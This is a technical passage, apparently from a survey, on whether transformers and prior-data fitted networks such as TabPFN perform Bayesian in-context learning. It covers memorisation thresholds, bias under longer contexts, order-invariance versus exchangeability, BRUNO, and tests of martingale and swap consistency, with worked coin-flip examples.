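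Wurgaft and colleagues turned the same idea into a numerical prediction. They studied linear regression, a classification problem, and sequences of balls drawn from urns with unknown contents. They modelled a network's output as a weighted average of the two ideal predictors. If s is the weight on the memorising predictor after N training steps, their formula is

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K,$$

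where ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average loss and ΔK is the extra penalty for its complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and a memorising predictor has to store all its tasks. Only three constants were fitted to the networks: α, γ and an exponent inside ΔK. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions for linear regression, and its predictions for the urns had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' own. That is impressive for three constants, though the test covered only sequences from the training tasks.

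The formula implies that the time before a network starts to memorise grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. More tasks make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in loss. If that advantage becomes tiny, the network may not switch to memorising within any training run.

In urn experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising, so they dispute that training on enough tasks only ever brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. Raventós and colleagues, however, quadrupled the training of a small regression network to 2 million steps, and the number of tasks it needed to generalise did not change. The drift may be too slow to show up in the regression runs, or the two problems may really differ. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open and list limited capacity and too little training among the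 possible causes.

### Whether to call the generalising network non-Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" in their title, but in the text they usually say the network is non-Bayesian *with respect to the training tasks*. The qualifier is essential because ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a normal prior, so a network that matches it predicts as a Bayesian would with a prior broader than the list of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues say that one should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, which seems a better question than whether it is.

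Training on log loss or squared error does not always lead to the prior that best fits the training sequences. This helps most users, because their tasks are new. The problem hardly arises for a PFN whose simulator draws a fresh task for every data set, because the number of training tasks then grows with the length of the training run. It matters more for networks trained on a limited collection of real tables.

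In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, a network partway between the two predictors mixes them with a weight s that depends on training and stays fixed while the network reads a new sequence. A Bayesian unsure which of two priors to use would update the weights as data came in. The effect of fixed weights shows up in an equal mixture of a rule that always predicts 1/2 and the uniform-prior rule (1 + h)/(2 + n). With 1 for heads, this mixture gives the sequence 110 probability 1/2 × 7/12 × 3/8 = 0.109 and the sequence 101 probability 1/2 × 5/12 × 1/2 = 0.104. Its predictions are order-invariant because both rules' predictions are, but the two sequences have the same number of heads and different probabilities, so the mixture is not exchangeable and no prior reproduces it. If the formula describes these networks correctly, those in the middle of the transition are not exactly Bayesian under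 any prior.

Agreement with ridge regression is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns only the mean prediction.

### When more data leaves the bias in place

Some errors come from the design of the network, and more context does not remove them. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, analyses them by treating a trained PFN as a fixed formula that turns a table into predictions. Let q be the network's probability for label y at input x, given a table $D_n$ of n rows, and let $p_0$ be the true probability. Then

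$$q(y\mid x,D_n)-p_0(y\mid x)=\underbrace{q(y\mid x,D_n)-\mathbb{E}[q(y\mid x,D_n)]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(y\mid x,D_n)]-p_0(y\mid x)}_{\text{bias}},$$

where the expectation is over tables of n rows from the true distribution. The first part is the luck of the particular table, and the second is the error that remains after averaging over all such tables.

The first part shrinks if no single row matters much. Nagler proves that if replacing one row changes the prediction by at most a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$, the first part is of order $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ with high probability. A transformer's *attention* operation forms weighted averages of the rows. In a network with one attention layer, each row's influence falls in proportion to $1/n$, so $\alpha = 1$ and the first part shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. This holds for any bounded weights and inputs, even in an untrained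 network, so steadier predictions on larger tables are not evidence of Bayesian updating.

The bias is harder to remove. For it to vanish across a wide range of true distributions, the prediction at x must eventually depend only on rows whose inputs are close to x. Suppose a method averages the labels within a window around x. If the window's width is fixed, the average always includes labels from places where the true probability is different. More rows make that average more precise but don't remove the bias, so the window has to narrow as the table grows.

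Attention with fixed weights does not narrow in this way. If it gives each row similar to x 20 times the weight of a dissimilar row, and one row in ten is similar, the similar rows receive 69% of the total weight whether the table has a hundred rows or a million. Later layers may still turn these averages into a good approximation, and training encourages this for tables of the sizes it includes. But nothing in the training objective makes the bias keep falling for larger tables.

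Nagler checked this on the original TabPFN, whose training tables had at most 1,023 rows. The test used 500 simulated data sets with five inputs, where the probability of a positive label rises and falls like a sine wave. The variance kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of rows. The squared bias fell until the table had about 1,000 rows, then levelled off well above zero. When Nagler gave the network only the rows nearest to each test point, the bias continued to fall, but the variance was slightly larger.

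The theorems cover a single layer and the experiment covers one simulated problem, so the remaining bias may be quite different in later versions of TabPFN. In the experiment, TabPFN's accuracy improved on tables larger than any in its training, mainly through lower variance rather than lower bias.

### A true distribution outside the model's class

An exact Bayesian predictor can also have a permanent error if its prior excludes the truth. Suppose its model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation fixed at 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. With enough data, its estimate of the mean converges to the true value, but the wrong standard deviation still adds 0.81 nats per measurement to its expected log loss, compared with predicting from the true distribution. More generally, Nagler shows that under suitable conditions the posterior predictive distribution converges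 to the member of the prior's support that is closest to the truth in KL divergence.

The (log T)/T bound that Ye and Namkoong proved gives a rate for this convergence. Let π and $\hat p_\theta$ be the prior and the class of distributions that de Finetti's theorem supplies for an infinitely exchangeable model. Suppose θ has d dimensions, and the test data are T independent draws from a distribution Q, which may lie outside the class. Let θ* be the parameter of the closest member. Their bound on the average extra loss is

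$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q(y_{1:T})}{\hat p(y_{1:T})}\right]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat p_{\theta^*})+O\!\left(\frac{\log T+\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}}{T}\right).$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains, however much data the model sees, when the model class does not contain the true distribution. The second is the error from having to find the best member of the class.

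The $\log T$ term comes from the same argument that bounds the excess log loss by $\log(1/w)$ for a source with prior probability $w$. A single value of a continuous parameter has prior probability zero, but $T$ observations aren't enough to distinguish values within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of each other. The prior probability of a neighbourhood of that size around $\theta^*$ is roughly $\pi(\theta^*)\,T^{-d/2}$, and minus its logarithm is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log T+\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))$. For a fair coin and a uniform prior, the total excess log loss is 1.59 nats after 100 flips (0.016 per flip) and 2.73 nats after 1,000 (0.0027 per flip).

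Ye and Namkoong think the bound partly explains why in-context learning often works on data unlike its training data. Even if the prior is badly wrong, the total penalty is a fixed number of nats as long as the prior has some density around θ*, so the penalty per observation shrinks as observations accumulate. The theorem also requires a well-defined closest member.

The bound's most demanding assumption is exact exchangeability, which trained models lack. Ye and Namkoong acknowledge that in practice a model can be exchangeable only over finite sequences, and that their theory does not account for the resulting error. The bound therefore applies to an ideal model, which a transformer may or may not come close to.

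The paper's simplified example is a transformer with one attention layer that predicts a label in linear regression from a fixed multiple of the average of input times label. When each input is a single number and the slope, inputs and noise all have variance 1, this average approaches the true slope as the context grows, so the right multiple for long sequences is 1. With only a few pairs, the average is noisy and a smaller multiple is better. If training sequences have eight pairs, the multiple that minimises the squared error averaged over the predictions in a sequence is 0.47.

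On a long sequence this network predicts only 0.47 times the true slope. For a true slope of 1, its extra loss settles at 0.14 nats per observation, whereas an exact Bayesian would learn the slope perfectly. Ye and Namkoong call every network of this form infinitely exchangeable because attention ignores order, but this establishes only order-invariance. The martingale property fails: after seven pairs, if the next pair is drawn from the network's own predictions, the expected new slope estimate is 6.6% closer to zero than the current one, so the (log T)/T guarantee does not apply.

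### Sequences longer than those in training

Full-size networks can do much better than this simplified one because they can adjust to the amount of data. Ye and Namkoong trained several transformers on linear-regression sequences of eight pairs, then measured how far their predictions diverged from the exact ones on longer sequences. A network with 0.2 million weights, designed to ignore the order of the pairs, remained accurate. A version of GPT-2 with 9 million weights did poorly, but improved when they removed its encoding of each pair's position. Training on longer sequences also helped, up to a point.

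Accurate predictions for the next label do not guarantee an accurate posterior for the coefficients. Ye and Namkoong also recovered a posterior from continuations simulated with the order-invariant network and compared it with the exact posterior. The table gives the KL divergence between the two for different training lengths and numbers of coefficients.

| Pairs per training sequence | 1 coefficient | 2 coefficients | 4 coefficients | 8 coefficients |
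|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.653 | 7.959 | 7.188 | 12.606 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 1.087 | 3.641 | 6.187 |
| 32 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 0.499 |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.187 |

Training on sequences of eight pairs is nearly enough for one coefficient, where the divergence is 0.083, but not for eight, where it is 6.187. A plausible reason is that the last prediction in each sequence uses only seven pairs, which cannot determine eight coefficients even without noise, so the network is never trained to predict from enough data. Its simulated continuations also soon become longer than any training sequence, and each later prediction depends on labels it has already generated. With 128 pairs, the divergence for eight coefficients falls to 0.187, still about eight times the divergence for one coefficient at that length. These are small, clean problems with a known noise level, whereas real tables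 often have dozens of columns.

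## Building order-invariance into the model

The order of exchangeable data is uninformative, but an ordinary transformer can still use it to predict. The transformer has two sources of information about order. A *position encoding* adds to each item a vector that depends on the item's place in the sequence. A *causal mask* lets each item draw on earlier items but not on later ones, so the network's internal representation of an item depends on what came before it. A designer can remove these sources, train the network to ignore them, or use a different kind of model.

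| Method | Order-invariant predictions | Exchangeable sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training sequences | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Average each prediction over all orders of the history | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Average the joint probability over all orders | Guaranteed up to a chosen length | Guaranteed up to a chosen length |
| Remove position encodings but keep a causal mask | Guaranteed only with one attention layer | Not guaranteed |
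| Let all observed items attend to one another, without position encodings | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Penalise breaks of the martingale property | Not guaranteed | Encouraged |
| Use a model that is exchangeable by design, such as BRUNO | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |

### Shuffling and averaging

If training presents every order of a sequence equally often, the training distribution is exchangeable up to the length of the sequences. Exchangeable predictions then minimize the expected log loss, though training doesn't guarantee that the network learns them. Ye and Namkoong trained on 32 orderings of each sequence, having found no significant difference between 16, 32 and 64. Their data came from a simulator, and a network probably learns more from a newly simulated task than from another ordering of an old one. Shuffling should help more with a limited collection of real tables, since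 even ten rows have 3.6 million orders.

Averaging can also happen after training. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) averages a model's predictions over random orders of the examples in its input. This makes the next prediction approximately order-invariant, and averaging over all orders would make it exactly so.

A stronger method is to average the joint probability of the whole sequence, as Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) do in *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes*:

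$$\hat q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}q(x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(n)}).$$

Averaging the model's probabilities over all orderings of a sequence makes it exchangeable for sequences of length n. For example, the forecaster from earlier, who moves the prediction halfway towards each result, gives 011 probability 5/64 but 101 and 110 only 3/64 each. After averaging, all three have probability 11/192. If the data are exchangeable, averaging never increases the expected log loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

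Averaging over every order takes a lot of computation, since even 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The averaged model also depends on the sequence length n chosen in advance. After one head, the averaged halfway rule gives a second head probability 0.750 if n = 2 and 0.771 if n = 3. The averages for different lengths therefore can't all come from a single model of an infinite sequence, which de Finetti's theorem requires.

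### Position encodings and masks

Attention computes weighted averages, which don't depend on the order of their terms. Removing the position encodings therefore makes a network with one attention layer order-invariant. With more layers, a causal mask makes the output depend on order again.

Suppose a model has one layer, which replaces each flip with the average of the flips that position can attend to, and the model's prediction is the average of the results. With a causal mask, the flips 1, 0, 0 become 1, 1/2, 1/3, so the prediction is 0.61. The flips 0, 0, 1 become 0, 0, 1/3, so the prediction is 0.11. Without the mask, every entry becomes 1/3 in both cases, and the prediction is 1/3 for either order.

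PFNs use this all-to-all mask. The labelled rows attend to one another but not to the rows being predicted, and each row being predicted attends to the labelled rows. *Neural processes*, a closely related family of networks, also map a set of observed points to predictive distributions at new inputs, and their transformer versions usually have a similar mask.

The word "exchangeability" can mislead here. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) uses it to mean that, for a fixed set of observed points, the model's predictions stay the same when those points or the points to be predicted are reordered. According to the paper, the architecture does not guarantee consistency, although training on random splits of the same function encourages it.

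Mortimer and colleagues note that neural processes typically lack one kind of consistency. Many of them treat the labels to be predicted as independent given the observed points. Suppose such a network has learned the uniform-prior coin rule perfectly and has seen one head. It predicts heads with probability 2/3 on each later flip, so it gives two more heads probability 4/9. Feeding the first predicted head back in before predicting the next flip gives 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, which is correct. This method captures the dependence between labels, but in a real network their joint probability can then depend on the order in which the network predicts them.

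### Why order-invariance is not enough

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, by Mittal, Li and colleagues, criticises earlier work for assuming that an all-to-all mask makes a model exchangeable. Their counterexample has three binary outcomes. The first two, Y₁ and Y₂, are independent, and each is 1 with probability 2/3. The third is 0 with probability (Y₁ + Y₂)/2. Swapping the first two outcomes leaves the third prediction unchanged, so the predictions are order-invariant, but the joint distribution is not exchangeable.

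Suppose the first outcome is 1. The model assigns probability 1/3 to the second outcome being 0. The third outcome is 0 with probability 1 if the second is 1, and with probability 1/2 if the second is 0. Averaging over the second outcome gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. In general, the expected third prediction is Y₁/2 + 1/3, whereas the martingale property requires 1/3, so the property holds after a 0 and fails after a 1. The joint probabilities also depend on order, since 110 has probability 4/9 and 011 has probability 1/9.

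A mask cannot rule this out because it only ensures that the network makes the same prediction for every ordering of a given history. Two-step symmetry, the other condition for exchangeability, requires a relation between predictions after different histories, and the mask does not enforce that relation.

### Checking the one-layer network

The previous section showed that Ye and Namkoong's one-layer attention model, which they call exchangeable for any fixed weight, can break the martingale property. A short calculation shows which weights do so. With a single input, the model's mean prediction at input x after t pairs is

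$$m_t(x)=\frac{G\,S_t\,x}{t+1},\qquad S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}x_iy_i,$$

where G is the trained weight. This is order-invariant for every G, since $S_t$ is a sum.

To check the martingale property, draw one more pair, with the label coming from the model's own prediction. Let the inputs have mean 0 and variance H. The new product of input and label then has expected value $GHS_t/(t+1)$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[m_{t+1}(x)]=\frac{Gx}{t+2}\left(S_t+\frac{GH\,S_t}{t+1}\right)=\frac{t+1+GH}{t+2}\;m_t(x).$$

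The expected new prediction equals the old one only if GH = 1. If GH is less than 1, each simulated pair moves the prediction towards zero on average.

Training does not lead to GH = 1, because some shrinkage helps on short sequences. For normal inputs, the best GH is below 1 at every finite training length. With eight pairs per sequence, and variance 1 for the slope, inputs and noise, the best G is 0.69. After seven pairs, the factor above is then 0.966. (The earlier version of this example divided by t instead of t + 1, which changes the best multiple to 0.47 but leaves the condition the same.)

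Even GH = 1 only makes the mean a martingale. Ye and Namkoong assume that the model's variances match those of the exact Bayesian predictor. Under that assumption, the model is order-invariant for every weight, but no nonzero weight makes it exchangeable. For example, suppose G and all the variance parameters are 1, and there are two labels, one at input 1 and one at input 2. The model centres its prediction for the second label it generates on the value of the first. The covariance of the two labels therefore equals the variance of the first, which is 2 if the model starts at input 1 and 5 if it starts at input 2. Exchangeability requires the covariance to be the same in both orders, and another nonzero G would only rescale both values.

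### Penalising breaks of the martingale property

Masks do not enforce the martingale property, so Ye and Namkoong also tried adding a penalty for violating it to the training loss. The penalty is the KL divergence between two predictions of the same label, one for the next step and one for the step after, with both treated as normal distributions. To get the two-step prediction, they sample the next pair from the network, add it to the history, predict again, and average over 50 such samples. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.1 after trying values from 0.001 to 100.

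The sampling takes a lot of compute, and the penalty covers only histories that come up in training. The penalty also targets a property weaker than exchangeability, so the halfway rule would incur no penalty. A network that predicts 1/2 for every flip, whatever it has seen, would also incur none, so weighting the penalty too heavily could train a network to ignore its data.

*Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a related penalty, but to make a network's outputs consistent when parts of its input are missing. It phases the penalty in with 100 warm-up steps, then a linear increase over the remaining 400 steps of the run. It chooses the penalty's weight by the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the network's outputs, which should guard against a penalty so strong that the outputs become useless.

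### BRUNO: exchangeable by design

BRUNO, the recurrent network from Korshunova and colleagues, is exchangeable whatever its weights, even before training. It converts each observation into new coordinates and applies a simple exchangeable model to those. For a sequence of images, it repeats these steps:

1. An invertible network turns the image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Each layer copies half of the numbers, then rescales and shifts the other half by amounts calculated from the copied half. Because the copied half is still there, one can undo every layer exactly.
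2. The model scores each number in z under its current prediction, which in the simplest version is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $v_n$.
3. It multiplies these densities together, and multiplies the result by a factor for how much the invertible network stretches or squeezes the space around x. This gives the predictive density of the image.
4. It updates the prediction for each number:

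$$\mu_{n+1}=(1-d_n)\mu_n+d_nz_n,\qquad v_{n+1}=(1-d_n)v_n+d_n(v-\rho),\qquad d_n=\frac{\rho}{v+\rho(n-1)}.$$

Here v is the variance of the number before the model conditions on any images, and ρ is the covariance between its values for any two images, with 0 ≤ ρ < v. To generate a new image, the model draws z from the current prediction and runs the invertible network backwards.

The updates look order-dependent because they process one image at a time, but the shrinking step size $d_n$ gives old and new images equal weight. With v = 1 and ρ = 1/2, the values 2 and then 0 move the mean from 0 to 1 to 2/3. The values 0 and then 2 leave it at 0 and then move it to 2/3. The variance goes from 1 to 0.75 to 0.67 in both cases and approaches v − ρ = 0.5. (Anyone implementing this should avoid the version in the paper's appendix, which has ρ − v instead of v − ρ. It would give a variance of 0.25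 after one image, which is below the 0.5 that remains even after infinitely many.)

The joint density of the images is the joint density of their z-values multiplied by one stretching factor per image. All the z-values have the same mean and variance, and every pair has the same covariance, so reordering them doesn't change their joint density. Reordering the stretching factors doesn't change their product either, so the images are exchangeable. For each coordinate, de Finetti's parameter is a hidden centre, as in the earlier example with normal measurements.

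Korshunova and colleagues mostly use a Student-t distribution instead of a normal one. This adds a hidden scale, so the predictions widen when the images vary more than expected. They found the Student-t version easier to train because anomalous inputs affect it less. Training fits the invertible network and each coordinate's variance and covariance together by minimising log loss. Prediction time grows in proportion to the number of images, whereas a normal model with arbitrary covariances needs time proportional to the cube of that number.

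BRUNO was tested on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, using classes absent from training. Given one example from each of 20 classes, it assigned a new image to the class whose example made that image most probable, and was right 69.2% of the time. Matching networks, which were built for this kind of classification, scored 93.8%. Further training on the classification task raised BRUNO's score to 91.3%. Most of the gap therefore came from training the model to generate images rather than classify them, not from its exchangeable structure.

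The guarantee restricts what the model can learn from a sequence. In the z-coordinates, every class has a single bell-shaped distribution, which new images can shift or rescale but can't split in two. A class with two distinct styles would be awkward to represent. A model can instead include the hidden parameter explicitly. Korshunova and colleagues discuss an example, the *neural statistician*, whose observations are independent given a shared hidden vector. This makes the model exchangeable and more flexible, but its joint probability is intractable, so training has to use a lower bound and an approximate posterior.

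Later work extended BRUNO to labelled data. *Continual learning via probabilistic exchangeable sequence modelling* (2025) builds on that version, which requires computation proportional to both the number of observations and their dimension. But as of late 2026, no transformer seems to have the same guarantee. Fortini and colleagues note that trained transformers typically produce only approximately exchangeable sequences, and look for weaker conditions under which future labels still become independent in the limit, given their inputs and a hidden parameter.

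### Two comparisons that seem to conflict

Even if order-invariance does not produce exchangeability, it might still improve predictions. Two papers from the same group at Columbia University appear to disagree about whether it does.

In the 2024 experiment from the previous section, Ye and Namkoong's network, with 0.2 million weights, predicted long sequences far better than a GPT-2 with 9 million weights. It also beat versions of GPT-2 that used shuffled data, the martingale penalty or no position encodings, and it recovered the posterior for the coefficients much more accurately.

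In 2025, Mittal and colleagues compared an all-to-all mask with an ordinary causal mask. The two did about equally well on sequences within the training length. On longer sequences, the causal network was about 10% better, and it was up to 20% more efficient in its use of training and data. The results were similar when they varied the noise and the number of inputs.

The designs explain most of the disagreement. Ye and Namkoong meant their small network to ignore order, and Mittal and colleagues list it among the designs that aim for order-invariance. But its mask is causal, so each observed pair attends only to itself and earlier pairs. With 12 layers, its predictions can depend on order even without position encodings, as in the example with averaged flips. The 2024 winner is therefore more like the 2025 winner than the 2025 loser, and neither paper found that an all-to-all mask improves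 predictions.

The 2024 result still helps explain what hurts a model. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and training on short sequences leaves the vectors for later positions untrained. This is probably a large part of why it failed on longer sequences, and removing the position encodings helped. The small network also put each input and its label into a single token, so it did not need positions to match them up. The two networks differed in size, token format, positions and mask, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The paper's appendix lists the same number of layers and the same widths for both networks, although one has 41 times as many weights.

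The 2025 comparison is much better controlled, because its two networks differed only in their masks. Both had four layers, used the same tokens, and were trained on functions drawn from a Gaussian process. Mittal and colleagues do not say whether the networks encoded positions, which would matter for the results on long sequences. They also don't establish why the causal mask did better on those sequences. One possible reason is that adding rows to a causal network leaves its representations of the earlier rows unchanged, and many of them therefore stay within the range that occurred in training. With an all-to-all mask, adding rows changes the representation of every row.

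An independent test by Mortimer and colleagues suggests that the training method matters more than the mask. The table shows the log-likelihood per label of two causal networks minus that of an all-to-all network, so a positive number means the causal network did better. In *dense* training, the network predicts from every prefix of a sequence in one pass. This requires a causal mask, because otherwise a label could leak into its own prediction.

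| Data | Causal, ordinary training | Causal, dense training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| Simulated tables | −0.020 | +0.007 |
| Protein measurements | −0.028 | +0.036 |
| Temperatures, filling gaps | −0.011 | +0.018 |

The causal mask alone slightly reduced accuracy here, unlike in the comparison by Mittal and colleagues, and dense training offset the loss. Giving the other networks the same amount of computation did not close the gap. Most of these differences are small, so the safest reading is that an all-to-all mask has no clear advantage in accuracy.

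Mortimer and colleagues also measured how far each network was from being exchangeable, using the KL divergence from its joint distribution to the version averaged over orders. They gave each network 20 points from a Gaussian process and had it predict 40 more, giving it the true value after each prediction. The causal network with dense training and the all-to-all network had similar divergences. On this problem, order-invariance therefore brought no visible gain even in exchangeability, the property it was meant to secure.

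An all-to-all mask makes long simulations require much more computation. When a causal network adds a simulated row, its calculations for earlier rows stay valid, so a program can store and reuse them. With an all-to-all mask, each new row changes the representation of every other row, so the network has to recompute them all. The computation needed to simulate T rows grows like T² with a causal mask and T³ with an all-to-all mask. For 1,000 rows, that is about 500,000 comparisons between rows per layer, against 333 million. Actual running times can differ by much less. When Mortimer and colleagues predicted temperatures one at a time, the all-to-all network took 3.6 times as long. The extra computation hardly matters for a PFN that reads a fixed table once and predicts all the test rows together, but it matters a great deal for recovering a posterior from hundreds of long rollouts.

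## Testing whether a trained model's predictions are coherent

Most of these methods encourage exchangeability without guaranteeing it, so anyone who wants to apply de Finetti's theorem to a trained network has to test the network first. The tests below require neither new data nor knowledge of the training prior, because they only compare the model's predictions with one another. No prior exactly reproduces predictions that fail a test. Predictions that pass may still be inaccurate, because a model that predicts 1/2 for every coin flip passes every test.

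Three rules for predicting coin flips serve as examples, each applied after 7 heads in 10 flips. The uniform-prior rule gives heads a probability of (1 + h)/(2 + n) after h heads in n flips, which is 0.667 here. The halfway rule moves its prediction halfway towards each result, so its prediction depends on the order of the flips. The *hedging* rule moves the uniform-prior prediction a tenth of the way towards 1/2, as an underconfident network might, which gives 0.65.

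### Shuffling the context

Put the observations in M random orders, and record the model's prediction $p_m$ for the same event each time. The spread of these predictions is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is their average. An order-invariant model has s = 0, apart from rounding. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, the relative standard error of s is about $1/\sqrt{2(M-1)}$, so 51 orders measure it to within about 10%. When there are many possible outcomes, the average KL divergence from each prediction to $\bar p$ is a better measure than the spread for one event.

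Seven heads and three tails have only 120 distinct orders, so we can check them all. Across these orders, the halfway rule's predictions have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Under a uniform prior, the posterior for the coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.13, so the variation due to order alone is larger than an ideal forecaster's remaining uncertainty about the bias.

TabPFN passes this test by design when we shuffle rows. Its predictions do depend on the order of the columns, as Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026) note in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*. TabPFN reduces this dependence by averaging over an ensemble of column orders. De Finetti's theorem doesn't require predictions to be invariant to column order, but any dependence that remains after averaging adds noise to the tests that follow.

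### Averaging the next prediction

The martingale property requires the expected next prediction to equal the current one. The *drift* is the difference between them:

$$b=\mathbb{E}[p_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}]-p_n.$$

For a coin, three predictions give the drift exactly. Let p be the current probability of heads, $g_1$ the probability after adding a head to the context, and $g_0$ the probability after adding a tail. Then

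$$b=p\,g_1+(1-p)\,g_0-p.$$

The uniform-prior rule's drift is exactly zero, as the earlier calculation showed. The hedging rule has $g_1=0.673$ and $g_0=0.604$, so its drift is 0.65 × 0.673 + 0.35 × 0.604 − 0.65, or about −0.0012.

If there are too many outcomes to try, the tester can sample S outcomes from the model's current prediction, add each to a fresh copy of the context, and average the new predictions. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the new predictions divided by √S. For the hedging rule the standard deviation is 0.033, so 100 samples give a standard error of 0.0033, nearly three times the drift. The drift would reach two standard errors only with about 3,300 samples, so a small test that finds no drift is weak evidence that there is none.

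The outcomes have to be sampled from the model. If they come instead from a coin whose real bias is 0.9, the uniform-prior rule's next prediction will rise to 0.685 on average, which is ordinary learning and does not violate the martingale property.

TabPFN predicts labels but not inputs, so testing it on tables also requires choosing a distribution for the next row's input. To calculate the drift exactly, Fortini and colleagues used a single input with four equally likely values and a binary label. This gives eight possible next rows, so calculating each drift requires predictions from the original table and from the eight tables made by adding one of those rows.

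The martingale property also applies many steps ahead, so a tester can simulate R continuations of K steps, average the final predictions, and subtract the current one. The standard error is the standard deviation of the final predictions divided by √R. Over 1,000 simulated flips, the hedging rule's average prediction falls from 0.65 to 0.60. The final predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so 100 continuations give a standard error of 0.009, which makes the drift obvious. This test takes 100,000 predictions instead of three, but it can reveal a steady drift that a network's numerical noise would hide in a single step.

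### Swapping the next two observations

Exchangeability also requires the next two observations to have the same joint probability in either order. For a pair of outcomes a and b, the discrepancy is

$$L(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a\mid x_{1:n})\,p(b\mid x_{1:n},a)}{p(b\mid x_{1:n})\,p(a\mid x_{1:n},b)}.$$

Computing L for a pair takes three predictions from the model, one from the current context, one after adding a and one after adding b. L has no sampling error for a given pair, because sampling only determines which pairs the tester checks. The average of |L| over S sampled pairs has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of |L| divided by √S. A single pair with L clearly different from zero shows that the model is not exchangeable.

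For a coin, this test repeats the previous one. Rearranging the formula for the drift gives

$$b=(1-p)\,g_0-p\,(1-g_1),$$

which is the probability of tails then heads minus the probability of heads then tails. The hedging rule gives these sequences probabilities of 0.2113 and 0.2125, and the difference is the drift of −0.0012.

| Rule, after 7 heads in 10 flips | Spread over orders | Drift | Heads-tails minus tails-heads |
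|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging | 0 | −0.0012 | 0.0012 |

With three or more outcomes, the swap can reveal a failure that the other two tests miss, as it does in the earlier example (ABBB..., BCCC... and CAAA...). For a table, the tester fixes two inputs and checks whether the joint probability of their labels depends on which label the model predicts first.

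A model is exchangeable if it passes the shuffling and swapping tests at every history, but nobody can check every history for a large network. If 300 randomly chosen histories produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of histories from the same source would fail. The source should match the intended use. For long simulations, it should be the model itself, because later predictions depend on what the model has already generated.

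### How much drift still lets predictions settle

A trained network's drift is almost never exactly zero, so it helps to know how much drift is harmless. A prediction after n observations is the starting prediction, plus the unexpected part of each change, plus the total drift so far:

$$p_n=p_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(p_k-\mathbb{E}[p_k\mid x_{1:k-1}]\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{n}b_k.$$

Here $b_k$ is the expected change at step k, given the first k − 1 observations. The middle sum is a martingale. If the total drift (the sum of the $b_k$) converges, the middle sum stays bounded, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A bounded martingale with bounded steps converges, so the predictions converge too. Statisticians have proposed several conditions that relax the martingale property but still guarantee a limit.

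| Condition | What the drift must do |
|---|---|
| Martingale (c.i.d.) | Equal zero at every step |
| Almost c.i.d. | Stay within a bound that shrinks to zero with probability one |
| Quasi-martingale | Have a finite expected total when signs are ignored: $\sum_k\mathbb{E}\lvert b_k\rvert<\infty$ |
| Signed condition | Have a remaining total that shrinks to zero with probability one when signs count: $\sum_{k\ge n}b_k\to 0$ |

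Battiston and Cappello introduced the almost c.i.d. condition in 2025, and the table uses Aswadi and colleagues' definition. The signed condition is weaker than the quasi-martingale one because positive and negative drifts can cancel. For example, suppose a model ignores its data and predicts heads with probability $1/2+(-1)^n/(4n)$ after n flips. The sizes of its drifts are about 1/(2n) and have an infinite sum, but the drifts alternate in sign and the predictions converge to 1/2.

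Two 2026 papers that share an author, Susan Wei, disagree about how the conditions relate. The later version of *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, by Fortini and colleagues, ranks them in a single chain. Aswadi and colleagues write that the literature has not compared the almost c.i.d. and quasi-martingale conditions. They treat the two as separate relaxations because a bound can shrink to zero without having a finite sum.

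However, predictions may not converge even if the bound on their drift shrinks to zero. Suppose a model ignores its data and predicts heads with probability $1/2+\sin(\log n)/4$. After n flips its drift is at most 1/(4n), yet its predictions keep swinging between 1/4 and 3/4 forever. According to Fortini and colleagues, Battiston and Cappello proved that their condition makes a sequence asymptotically exchangeable, so the condition presumably also limits the total drift.

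How the quasi-martingale and almost c.i.d. conditions compare depends on the exact limit placed on the bounds. For coins, if the almost c.i.d. bounds need only have a finite sum with probability one, the quasi-martingale condition is stronger, because a sum with a finite expected value is finite with probability one, but the converse can fail. If the sum must have a finite expected value, the two conditions are equivalent. Either definition therefore allows a single chain for coins. For data with infinitely many possible events, the comparison is harder because the almost c.i.d. condition may require one bound to cover every event, while the quasi-martingale condition treats each event separately.

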